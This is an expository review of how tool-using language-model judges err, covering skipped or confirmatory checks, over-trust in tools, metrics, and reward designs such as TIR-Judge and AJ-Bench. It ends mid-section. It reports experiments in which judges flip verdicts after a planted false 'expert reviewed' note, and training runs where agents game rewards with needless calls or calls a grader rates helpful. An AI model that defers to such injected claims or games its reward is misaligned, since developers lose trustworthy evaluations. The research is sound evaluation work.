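# How language-model judges go wrong when they call tools

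## How a judge that calls tools reaches a verdict

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another system's work, such as an answer, a program, a report, or the record of an agent's actions. Developers use judges to compare models and to supply the reward signal in training, so a judge's errors affect both the comparisons and the trained models. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer gives a strong model the grading criteria and one or more responses, and the model scores a single response, picks the better of two, or works through a checklist. Human graders are slower and cost more, and older automatic metrics, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, often agree poorly with people on open-ended tasks.

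The simplest judge decides from text alone. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this judge's verdict as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the evaluated work and $C$ is everything else in the prompt, such as a rubric. The judge's only other source is its parametric knowledge, meaning what the model holds from training, and together these are often not enough. For example, an agent's log may end with a message that it renamed every file in a folder, when a dozen files still have their old names and the judge cannot open the folder to check. Or a medical report may give a dosage when the current prescribing information is neither in the prompt nor reliably in the model's memory. The judge then falls back on its prior expectations, and may mark down a valid approach because it is unfamiliar.

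*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges with and without the source material. All three did better with it, but none reached an F1 score of 0.5. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with either kind of wrong verdict. With the source material, the judges' scores rose from 0.193 to 0.336, from 0.185 to 0.379, and from 0.217 to 0.476.

A tool-using judge can fetch such evidence before it decides by running the program, opening the folder or searching the web. Much of the literature calls this "Agent-as-a-Judge", after a system by Zhuge and colleagues that graded coding agents. The survey's definition also includes panels of models that criticise one another's reasoning without calling any tool, so a paper with this label in its title may describe a judge that checks nothing outside the text.

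For the November 2026 revision of the survey, You and colleagues classified by hand the tools used in 34 papers on tool-using judges. The judges run code in 17 papers, search the open web in 13, and search a local store, such as a fixed document collection, in 8. Vision models appear in 7 papers and solvers or theorem provers in 5. Command shells, image operations, control of a graphical interface and translation each appear in two or three. Some papers use several tools, so the counts total 60, and the survey's percentages are shares of those 60 uses. Code execution, for example, makes up 28.3% of the uses but appears in half of the papers. The 34 papers are a subset of the field, so the ranking is a better guide than the exact numbers.

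In the survey's first version, from January 2026, You and colleagues sorted tools by purpose instead. Some calls collect evidence that the judge must then interpret, such as a screenshot or an execution log. Others test a specific claim, as when a theorem prover checks one step of a proof. A judge can misread a screenshot far more easily than a prover's yes-or-no result.

### The judging loop

The survey's formal account is a loop. The judge starts from a state $s_0$, which holds the evaluated work and the instructions. At each step $t$ it chooses an action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and receives a tool result, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$. It then updates its state:

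$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When it stops, it turns the last state into a verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

The policy $\pi$ determines the next action $a_t$, either by following a fixed script or by letting the model choose based on what it has seen so far. The sign $\sim$ means the choice may be random, so the same state can lead to different actions on different runs. $\Omega$ is the tool and whatever it acts on, and $o_t$ is the result it returns. The function $u$ updates the state with that result, and $g$ turns the final state into a score, a preference or a pass/fail decision. Checking ends at $T$, which a developer can fix in advance or leave to the judge. In a simple judge, the state is the growing text in the model's context, and one model serves as $\pi$, $u$ and $g$.

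Suppose a judge has to grade a Python function that should sort a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The submitted function has one line, `return sorted(set(xs))`. Because `set` removes duplicates, any list with a repeated number comes back too short, though the line looks reasonable.

At the start, $s_0$ holds the task and the code. The judge chooses $a_0$, a run on [3, 1, 2], and the interpreter returns $o_0$ = [1, 2, 3]. The state $s_1$ now records that the function sorted one short list correctly. The judge could stop there, but it chooses $a_1$, a run on [2, 1, 2], and $o_1$ is [1, 2]. The state $s_2$ also records that the function returned only two numbers when given three. With $T = 2$ the judge stops, and $g(s_2)$ is a fail, which is correct.

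### Where errors enter

The judge may see the name of a reliable built-in function, `sorted`, and pass the code without calling a tool ($T = 0$). It can also err by running a check whose outcome it could have worked out by reading, which takes time and may let a faulty tool mislead it. A judge that does call a tool may stop too soon, since the natural verdict after $o_0$ alone is a pass. Some systems stop when several evaluators agree, others when the result no longer changes or the evidence seems sufficient. You et al. caution that none of these signals alone shows that the judge's confidence is well calibrated.

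More checking does not help a judge that tests the wrong thing. Runs on [9, 7], on [5, 4, 3] and on an empty list all return correct output, because none of these lists contains a repeat. Such runs are called confirmatory checks because their results are likely to agree with the judge's first guess whether or not it is true. A web search that repeats the wording of a doubtful claim can have the same defect if it mostly returns pages that make the claim. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported despite failures in its evidence, and a long record of passed tests is one example.

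$\Omega$ itself can also return a wrong result, even when the judge makes a good tool call. The machine may load an older copy of the file. The test harness (the code and set-up that run the program and report the outcome) may ignore repeats when it compares lists, and so print "passed" for [1, 2] when the right answer is [1, 2, 2].

The judge can misread a correct result. It may see that the numbers in [1, 2] ascend but miss that one has been dropped. It can also give a result too little or too much weight. If it is sure that `sorted` works, it may blame its own test and dismiss a true result. If it treats any output as final, it will accept the harness's false "passed". This second error is over-trust in a tool, which means accepting a tool result as settling the matter although the tool may be wrong or may not test the question. Misreading and misweighing both happen in the update $u$,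 and they are hard to tell apart from outside because either can leave the same wrong sentence in the state.

That sentence then stays there. Suppose $s_2$ contains the note "duplicates handled". A later step that drafts the grading report, or a second model that works from the first one's notes, starts from the note and may never look at the output again. You et al. describe this hazard in multi-stage systems, where a flawed rubric or faulty extraction constrains every later judgement, and in judges with memory, which can carry a mistake from one case to the next.

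Even with a correct state, $g$ can go wrong. For example, a judge may record that a number went missing but still pass the code, perhaps because it puts the wrong label in the answer field or because a note in the prompt claims that an expert has approved the work. In the second case, called deference, the judge reaches the right conclusion from the evidence and then changes its verdict to match someone's stated opinion.

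### Counting wrong verdicts

A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts can be wrong in two directions. A false accept passes flawed work, and a false reject fails correct work. Precision is the share of the passed work that is in fact good, and recall is the share of the good work that the judge passes. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

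The table shows three invented judges, each grading the same 100 pieces of work, of which 50 are good and 50 flawed.

| Judge | Good, passed | Good, failed (false rejects) | Flawed, passed (false accepts) | Flawed, failed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Very strict | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

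The judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.67 without examining any of the work. Its recall is 1 because it rejects no good work, and its precision equals the share of good work in the set, which here is half. If 80% of the work were good, it would score 0.89. The very strict judge also scores 0.67, although it accepts no flawed work and rejects half of the good work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tool-using judges, uses F1 as its main measure, and readers of such scores also need to know the mix of good and flawed work. The score also depends on whether the judge is meant to find good work or flawed work. If the target is flawed work, the judge that accepts everything scores 0.

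*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy instead, the mean of the share of good work that the judge passes and the share of flawed work that it fails. A judge that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, whatever the mix of good and flawed work. The paper also reports the two shares separately, which is more useful because it makes it possible to see which kind of error changed. Its judges had to decide whether a recording of someone using a computer fulfilled an instruction. On the 528 harder cases, Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with openly available weights, scored 77.6% when it received the recording in a single request and 70.4% when it inspected it through tools. The loss came entirely from valid recordings, those that fulfilled the instruction. The model passed 93.8% of them in the single request and 75.3% with tools, while the share of invalid recordings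 it rejected rose from 61.5% to 65.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 68.6% to 80.9% with tools and improved on both valid and invalid recordings.

A judge's errors also distort the scores of the systems it tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. If a system's true accuracy is $\theta$, this judge passes on average $0.9\theta + 0.3(1-\theta)$ of its answers. A system that is right 20% of the time appears to score 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time 84%, so a true gap of 70 points shrinks to 42.

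*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of the grading checklist, measured against gold labels, which are trusted verdicts from outside the judge. These rates show which requirement the judge gets wrong and whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects, but they don't show which step of the loop failed.

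### Finding the step that failed

A judge could wrongly accept the sorting function because it ran nothing, tested only lists without repeats, loaded a stale file, misread the output, relied on a bad note or gave way to a reviewer. The verdict is "pass" in every case, so it doesn't show which error occurred. A correct verdict can also come from a faulty process. A judge that misread [1, 2] as correct, then failed the code for being a one-line function, would count as accurate.

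To isolate a cause, researchers run the judge twice and change one thing. For example, in *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) have a tool-using judge grade each item three times, then three more times with a false note added. The note claims that a domain expert has already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The majority verdict in each set of three runs counts as the judge's verdict. The harmful flip rate is the share of verdicts correct without the note that become wrong with it. The work, the tools and the model stay the same, so the note is the likely cause of a flip, but a judge whose verdict on an item varies between runs will sometimes flip by chance. Taking majorities reduces that problem, and repeated runs without the note can measure what remains.

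Comparisons between judges with and without tools rarely isolate the effect of tool calls. When Qwen 3.6 27B judged the AgentHorizon recordings in a single request, it saw screenshots merged into two-by-two grids, whereas with tools it chose which screenshots to open. The 7.2-point drop therefore cannot be attributed to tool calls alone.

Another method is to plant an error, so that the experimenter knows where it is. With the sorting judge, one could intercept $o_1$ and replace the true [1, 2] with a false [1, 2, 2]. A pass would show that the judge accepted a bad result, and its next steps would show whether it tried to confirm that result. Lù and colleagues planted their errors in the work being judged. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded a performance of each, and the researchers then swapped the recordings. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with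 a triangle, but the recording shows 115 steps of drawing, recolouring and exporting a logo with a pentagon. The run looks successful unless the judge checks the shape.

A test that uses planted errors also needs clean cases, because without them a judge can get credit for detecting faults that it cannot detect. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges on records of agents' tool calls, includes clean records and counts any flag on one as a false alarm. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to notice than naturally occurring ones, so a judge's detection rate on them may not hold in ordinary use.

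Researchers can also read the judge's own steps. The log of calls shows whether the judge called a tool, what arguments it used, and what came back. *ToolFailBench* (2026) grades only the recorded calls, whatever the model's answer suggests, because some models write text that merely resembles a call. It is harder to tell whether a judge misread a result or understood it and set it aside. Researchers have to rely on the judge's written reasoning for that, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier findings that such reasoning often justifies a conclusion the model had already reached. In their own experiment, they had another model compare the steps with and without the note and name the failure. That model is also a judge, so its labels need checking too.

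Reading a log backwards from a bad outcome also makes it easy to blame the wrong step. According to *FALAT* (2026), models that diagnose failed runs often mistake a later consequence for the cause. The paper defines a step as decisive only if correcting it would recover the right output. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, run a test of this kind. They restore the environment to its state just before a chosen step, substitute one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then repeat the procedure with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract the second success rate from the first to account for runs that would have recovered anyway. For the sorting judge, this would mean going back to $s_1$ and replacing a run on [5, 4, 3] with one on [2, 1, 2]. If the judge fails the code after the new test but not after repeating the old one, a better test would have been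 enough to correct the verdict.

Replaying a run seems worth the trouble. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work in which the rule "always blame the last step" matched the labels 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks, which score a diagnosis against the opinion of a person or a model. In their own tests, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. They caution that an effective repair need not be made at the original cause. A replay must also reproduce the first run faithfully, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) finds no reported measurement of this for several replay methods. Faithful replay would be difficult for a judge that searches the live web, since the pages may change before the second run.

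Much of the evidence on tool errors comes from agents doing tasks rather than judging. The agents in *ReplayRCA* handled refunds and stock for a simulated shop. *AgenTracer* (2025), which plants faults in successful runs so that the decisive step is certain, also draws on task agents, as do *FALAT* and *ToolFailBench*. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) places 1,430 agent runs in a category for failures to retrieve, interpret, share, verify or use evidence. The category's subtypes, such as misreading or ignoring a tool result, fit judges well enough, but their frequencies may differ. An agent works toward a goal and often learns from the next step that something went wrong, whereas a judge starts from finished work, often with a confident account of its success attached, and may get no signal that its verdict is mistaken.

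## Deciding whether to call a tool: TIR-Judge and a routed annotator

Before a judge can choose a good test or read its result, it has to decide whether to call a tool at all. A call takes time and money, and it can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Let $e_0$ be the judge's error rate without the call, $e_1$ its error rate with the call, $L$ the loss from a wrong verdict, and $c$ the cost of the call. The expected loss is $e_0L$ without the call and $e_1L + c$ with it, so the call is worth making when

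$$(e_0 - e_1)L > c$$

Suppose a judge gets 20% of a certain kind of case wrong, and running the code would lower this to 12%. With $L = 1$ and $c = 0.02$, the left side is 0.08, which is greater than $c$, so the judge should make the call. Suppose instead that the judge gets 3% wrong without the tool and 4% wrong with it. The left side is then −0.01, so the call does harm even if $c = 0$, and a larger $L$ makes the harm worse.

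Extra evidence can raise the error rate, because $e_0 - e_1$ is the share of verdicts that the call corrects minus the share that it spoils. When a judge is already right 97% of the time, a call can correct at most three verdicts in a hundred, while a crashed program, a bad test or a misread result can spoil any of the other 97. If the call corrects two and spoils three, the error rate rises from 3% to 4%.

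The rule is hard to apply because a judge doesn't know $e_0$ and $e_1$ for a given case, so developers use substitutes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the November revision of the survey by You and colleagues, describes judges that follow fixed rules based on the type of task, judges that call a tool when the evidence so far looks weak, and judges that use one tool result to guide the next call.

### A router in front of three tools

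In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built an annotator that picks the better of two responses. It has a fact checker that searches the web, a code checker and an arithmetic checker. The code and arithmetic checkers both use OpenAI's code interpreter, but with different instructions, because the ordinary code tool did poorly on maths in early trials.

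A language model first reads each response and answers set questions about it. For the code checker there is one question, whether the text might benefit from running code. The arithmetic checker also has one, whether the text involves maths that may benefit from careful checking. The fact checker has five:

- whether the text contains facts that a web search could check
- whether it could come from a wiki page
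- whether it is a solution to a maths problem
- whether it gives a word count
- how likely a search is to help pick the better response, from 0 to 5

Each tool has its own rule that uses these answers to determine whether the tool runs. A selected tool runs once per response, although by default the fact checker can make up to three searches per fact. The model then receives both responses with the tool results and chooses between them.

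If no tool suits either response, the system returns the verdict of the baseline, an ordinary annotator without tools. If tools suit only one response, the system chooses between the baseline and the tools with equal probability.

The router recognises types of task fairly well. On the three datasets that match the tools, it fell back on the baseline for 0.2% of pairs in competition programming, 0.3% in hard arithmetic and 2.2% in long factual answers. On chat and safety questions, where the tools are of little use, it fell back for 73.9% of pairs.

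The table below converts some of the accuracy figures from Findeis and colleagues into error rates. With the short prompt, the model is only asked to select the better text, while the longer ArenaHard prompt also has it write its own answer for comparison.

| Task | Baseline | Error without tools | Error with tools | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 | 69% | 29% | 40 |
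| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 62% | 28% | 34 |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 37% | 19% | 18 |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 22% | 20% | 2 |
| RewardMATH (maths problems) | GPT-4o, short prompt | 24.6% | 7.3% | 17.3 |
| RewardMATH (maths problems) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 12.1% | 7.5% | 4.6 |

Within each task, the rows differ mainly in the error rate without tools, while the rate with tools barely changes. On long factual answers, a better prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's errors from 37% to 22%, so adding tools then reduced errors by 2 points instead of 18. Under the rule, the call is then worth making only if it costs less than $0.02L$. A developer who had tried only the short prompt would greatly overestimate how much the tools help.

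The results were worse on other maths and coding tasks. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the annotator with tools agreed with the correct label only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard baseline beat every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, GPT-4-class baselines were already right more than 97% of the time, and adding tools lowered their accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the code-execution pipeline is the cause.

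That drop resembles the second worked example, and the routing question probably contributed to it. The question checks whether the tool is relevant, but it doesn't estimate $e_0$. Almost any program "might benefit from running code", so the question does little to separate programs the judge would misjudge from those it already judges correctly.

On chat and safety questions, the system lost less than 2 points. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the cases in which it had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked the responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the baseline was wrong too, so the tool call had not turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

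They also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without a router, leaving it to decide when to use them. Its accuracy was about the same as without tools, or worse, on all four datasets tested. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give a verdict in a readable format. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what current models do without a router. They advise developers to limit each tool they add to a narrow range of tasks where it very likely helps.

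### Training the judge to decide

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge trained to decide whether to call a tool without a separate router. TIR-Judge is a small Qwen3 model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, that has access to a Python interpreter. It writes some reasoning, can run code and read the output, and continues until it scores a response or picks the best one.

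In one example, a tool call is clearly worth making. The judge must compare two letters that should be entirely in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge ran a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 Os and found lower-case text in the second letter, so it chose the first. Qwen3-8B without tools counted 23 and 20 but claimed that the second letter had more, and chose that one.

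However, giving the untrained model an interpreter can lower its accuracy. When Qwen3-8B scored responses one at a time, adding Python reduced its average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of maths, science, coding and instruction-following questions, from 61.1% to 56.7%. On IFBench, which also tests how well a judge can tell whether responses follow instructions, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. After training, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 70.3% on PPE Correctness and 66.8% on IFBench.

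Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The judge attempts each training example eight times, and the training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future. The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- **Correctness, $R_c$.** The verdict must match the known preference. If the judge scores responses separately, the better one must get a strictly higher score.
- **Format, $R_f$.** The verdict and any code must appear in the required tags. On safety and general-helpfulness questions, the judge must also call no tool.
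- **Tool use, $R_t$.** All code must run without errors, and the judge may make at most three calls.

The parts combine as follows, where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1])$$

A wrong verdict therefore gets no reward, however careful the checking. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the judge followed all the rules, but only 0.1 if any code failed, the judge made a fourth call, or it ran Python on a safety question. After an error, the judge receives the last line of the error message and can try again, but in training, a failed call reduces the reward for a correct verdict by 90% even if the judge recovers.

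This reward contains no bonus for calling a tool. If the tool-use condition is read literally, a run without any code satisfies it, so a correct guess on a maths problem gets the same reward as a correct calculation. A call can increase the expected reward only by making the verdict more likely to be right, and it also risks an error.

The figures from the first worked example show how this could lead to skipped checks. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time without a call and 88% with one. If code fails in a share $f$ of runs, regardless of whether the verdict is right, the expected reward with a call is $0.88(1 - 0.9f)$. This falls below 0.80, the expected reward without a call, once $f$ passes about 10%. Beyond that point, training favours skipping a call that would make the judge more accurate. If the call adds 2 points of accuracy instead of 8, the threshold is about 2.7%.

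Xu and colleagues report code error rates of about 5.9% for the untrained model with tools and 1.4% for TIR-Judge-Zero. If these are shares of runs, the penalty would not discourage the most useful calls, but it could discourage marginal ones early in training, before the model learns to write reliable code.

The choice of training examples also favors shorter runs and fewer tool calls. TIR-Judge-Zero learns partly by imitating its own successful runs. For each question, Xu and colleagues keep one correct run without errors, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest calls. A second version, TIR-Judge-Distill, starts instead from about 10,000 correct runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model.

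The ban on tools applies to the training examples on helpfulness and safety, about 19% of the total. It probably prevents many useless calls, but it is coarse. For example, a request for a 200-word summary might fall under general helpfulness, but checking the summary's length means counting words, which Python does better than a language model.

#### What the ablations cover

Xu and colleagues did not remove the call limit, the penalty for failed code or the ban on tools one at a time, so the effect of each on tool use is unknown. They did train a version on the same examples with code execution switched off. It was less accurate on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly better on chat and safety, which gives the ban some support. Training only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other tasks, which they attribute largely to a shortage of examples that need tools.

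Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, reward suitable calls directly, which TIR-Judge's reward doesn't do. Their judge compares two long answers after searching for evidence, and its reward is

$$R = R_{EM} + \text{sign}(R_{EM}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{tool}$$

Here $R_{EM}$ is positive when the verdict is correct, $R_{tool}$ rewards choosing a suitable tool, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because of the sign term, the judge gets credit for its tool use only when the verdict is correct.

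With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter judge reached 91.3% accuracy on their own test sets, against 68.0% for a text-only judge further trained on the same examples. But the test sets favour searching, because a model wrote the better answer in each pair with a reference document and the worse one without it.

### How often judges skip checks or make needless ones

Running every case with and without the tool would show how often judges skip useful calls and how often they make needless ones. A skipped call matters if the judge is right only with the tool, and a call is needless if the judge would have been right without it. The studies of judges provide only some of these counts.

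The fallback rates from Findeis and colleagues set limits on both errors. On the datasets that match the tools, their system used no tools on at most 2.2% of pairs, so it rarely skipped checking altogether. On chat and safety questions, it used tools on 26.1% of pairs, and some of those calls may have been useful.

Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made so many tool calls that it ran out of turns before finishing. They blame this for several declines in its accuracy when they gave it tools. In pairwise comparisons, for example, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 69.5% on the coding part of RM-Bench. But it rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness. They don't report how many of its calls were unnecessary.

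*AgentV-RL* (2026) compares tool use in correct and incorrect verdicts from a verifier of maths solutions that was limited to three Python calls. The verifier used tools slightly more when its verdict was correct. It may have skipped useful checks when it went wrong, or problems that are easy to check with code may be easier to judge. The verifier had improved substantially over the base model before it received Python.

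More detailed evidence comes from models that answer questions instead of judging. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates need (whether a model requires the tool to succeed) from utility (whether the call improves the result). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misjudged need in both directions, so it made wasteful calls and missed useful ones. Several models called a calculator on nearly every artificial arithmetic problem, including problems that they could solve alone and on which the call made the result worse. A calculator gives the same correct answer every time, so the fault must lie in how the models used it.

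Some measurements leave out skipped calls by design. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how agents learn to use tools, uses GPT-6.1-Sol to assess whether the first call in a run was justified. The study includes only runs with at least one attempted call and acknowledges that this misses direct answers where a tool would have helped. A model that made one justified call across 100 cases and skipped 50 necessary ones would get a perfect score. *ToolFailBench* counts skipped calls on tasks that require a tool.

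#### Why judges skip checks

A judge may skip a check because it is confident in its answer, but that confidence can be badly misplaced. In the competition-programming test, the baselines preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written all the incorrect solutions, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour code that resembles what they would write. If so, a judge that called a tool only when it had low confidence would skip many of the cases where it most needed one.

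A fluent response can have a similar effect. Findeis and colleagues warn that judges may give too much weight to writing quality and rely on style when they can't follow the code. To make their pairs of long factual answers, they changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The flawed answer reads as smoothly as the original, so its style gives the judge no reason to search.

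Training can also make a judge skip checks if it penalises calls or failed code, as in the calculation for TIR-Judge.

#### Why judges call too often

The simplest reason is that many training methods reward only the final answer. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a needless call then does not reduce the reward as long as the answer is right. A model can learn to call whatever tool is available, which may be what happened with the calculator.

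Rewarding visible effort makes this worse. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained agents that answer questions about images. One version got credit for calls whose stated goal suited the task, but no extra credit for finding new information and no penalty for repeating a goal. It made 5.36 calls per question, and its average score on search tasks fell to 34.58. With the full reward, the score was 69.63 and the agent made about 1.6 calls per question, roughly 71% fewer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since the lower score comes from the end of a training run that had broken down.

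A reward can also distort tool calls without making them more frequent. In *FaithEyes* (2026), another study of agents that work with images, the tool reward depends on the share of calls that a grading model rates as helpful. Accuracy was highest when this reward had a weight of 0.2 and fell at larger weights, because the agent began to favor calls that would be rated helpful over correct answers. It made about one call per question throughout.

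### Whether penalties for needless calls cause skipped checks

A flat penalty $p$ on every call changes the rule to $(e_0 - e_1)L > c + p$. In the first worked example, the call reduces expected loss by 0.08 and $c$ is 0.02, so any penalty above 0.06 would make the judge skip a worthwhile check. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also objects that uniform penalties and hard limits may discourage calls on difficult questions as well as easy ones.

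*Spurious Tool Use* penalises only unnecessary calls, with a penalty weight of 0.5. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, labels each call as necessary or unnecessary. This works only if the model in training can tell which calls are necessary.

Suppose ten cases look alike to a judge, which would get seven right without a tool and the other three only with one. A correct verdict scores 1, and a needless call loses 0.5. The judge scores 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 if it always calls the tool and 7 if it never does. Training therefore favours skipping all ten calls, including the three necessary ones, even though only needless calls are penalised. If the split were six and four, always calling would score 7 and never calling would score 6, so training would favour calling.

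Some methods try to teach the distinction directly. *Learning When Not to Act* has the model attempt each question several times, at least some of them without tools, so that training can compare the results. *LocalAgent* (2026), a system that verifies fine details in images, labels its training examples in advance. It labels an example as needing a tool if the model gets it right only with one, and as not needing a tool if the model gets it right alone. Some examples of both kinds are labeled "uncertain" instead. Training then rewards a valid call on examples that need a tool, rewards it less on uncertain ones, and slightly penalizes it on the rest. Because the labels come from the model's own results, they are closer to an estimate of $e_0$ than a router's checks on the type of text are.

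*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) has the most relevant measurements. It studies a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, and counts calls separately on questions the model answers correctly without the tool and questions it doesn't. For Qwen2.5-VL, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool raised the number of calls on both kinds of question. Training without access to the tool lowered the number on both. Calls then did less harm, mainly because the model had stopped making them. Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with this kind of tool, changed much less.

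Neither change penalized needless calls, so this is only indirect evidence that such penalties cause skipping. It does suggest that a model with little experience of a tool responds to crude incentives by calling it more often or less often on all questions. Direct feedback on whether to call the tool seems to help. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen3 model scored 80.83% on a test of when to call a tool, compared with 72.46% when trained without the reward for classifying that decision correctly.

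It is still unclear whether different penalties change how often judges skip necessary tool calls. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge with only one set of penalties and didn't count the necessary calls it skipped. A direct test would be to train several copies of the same judge with different penalties, then compare how often each one skips the tool on cases it gets right only with the tool.

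## Deciding when to stop checking: AJ-Bench

After each tool call, a judge must decide whether to make another or give its verdict. It may pass work with a fault in a part it never checked if it stops too early, but continuing too long wastes calls and may alter the files it is inspecting. AJ-Bench (Shi et al., April 2026) largely leaves this decision to the judge, which chooses its own tool calls and stops when it is ready to give a verdict or reaches a turn limit.

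AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. Of the trajectories, 183 are answers to search tasks, such as finding three films that opened on the same day in mainland China and the United States. Another 229 come from agents that changed files or a Postgres database, and 104 come from agents that edited presentations, text documents or spreadsheets through a graphical interface.

Shi and colleagues replay the recorded actions in order to rebuild the files, database or desktop as the agent left them, so that the judge can inspect the result. They kept an office task only if repeated replays ended in the same state. Judges of search tasks instead browse the live web, where a page may have changed since the agent read it.

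Most labels come from people or from checking scripts whose results people reviewed. For the 27 wide-search trajectories, where the task is to produce a long list, the labels come from a majority vote of six models. These include versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also tested as judges. Brown and colleagues reused AJ-Bench tasks for their false-note experiment.

### How much the tools helped

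With tools, the F1 score (out of 100) rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. These are unweighted averages over seven task types, so 24 text-document trajectories count as much as 156 deep-search ones. GPT-5 mini gained 18 to 31 points on the office tasks but only 2 to 7 on the others. Weighting each task type by its number of trajectories reduces GPT-5 mini's overall gain from 13.4 points to about 9.5.

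Shi and colleagues claim that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best unaided ones. DeepSeek does, but GPT-5 mini does not beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 75.1 without tools. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini reaches 76.0, but a lead of about one point is within the variation between runs. Tools also lowered some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks, and GPT-5 mini fell from 60.8 to 51.1 on wide search when it had to write out its reasoning before each action.

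Another point of comparison is a judge that accepts everything. From the published error rates, we can calculate the share of good work in each task type, and then that judge's F1 score.

| Task type | Good work | Accepts everything | GPT-5 mini with tools | DeepSeek with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 47% | 64.1 | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 66% | 79.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Files | 45% | 62.0 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
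| Databases | 47% | 63.9 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 50% | 66.7 | 76.3 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 50% | 66.7 | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 50% | 66.7 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 67.1 | 72.4 | 77.3 |

Nine of the 13 unaided judges score below 67.1, including GPT-5 at 61.0. On deep search, even GPT-5 mini with tools scores lower than a judge that accepts everything. It still rejects 63% of the flawed items there, so its verdicts carry information.

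The comparison also shows that F1 can rise partly because a judge passes more work. With tools, DeepSeek's F1 on deep search rose by 19 points. Its false-reject rate fell from 49% to 17%, but its false-accept rate rose from 21% to 36%. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two error rates equally, rose by only about 8 points.

False accepts are also the larger problem on the data tasks. DeepSeek with tools passed 49% of the flawed file trajectories and 57% of the flawed database ones, but rejected only 9% and 6% of the good ones. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make such errors easier to see by computing F1 for unmet criteria rather than met ones. They do this because 66.3% of the criteria are met in their test set of 2,464 rubric judgements on investment-banking work. The same change would lower DeepSeek's score on database tasks from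 73 to about 58.

### Stopping too early

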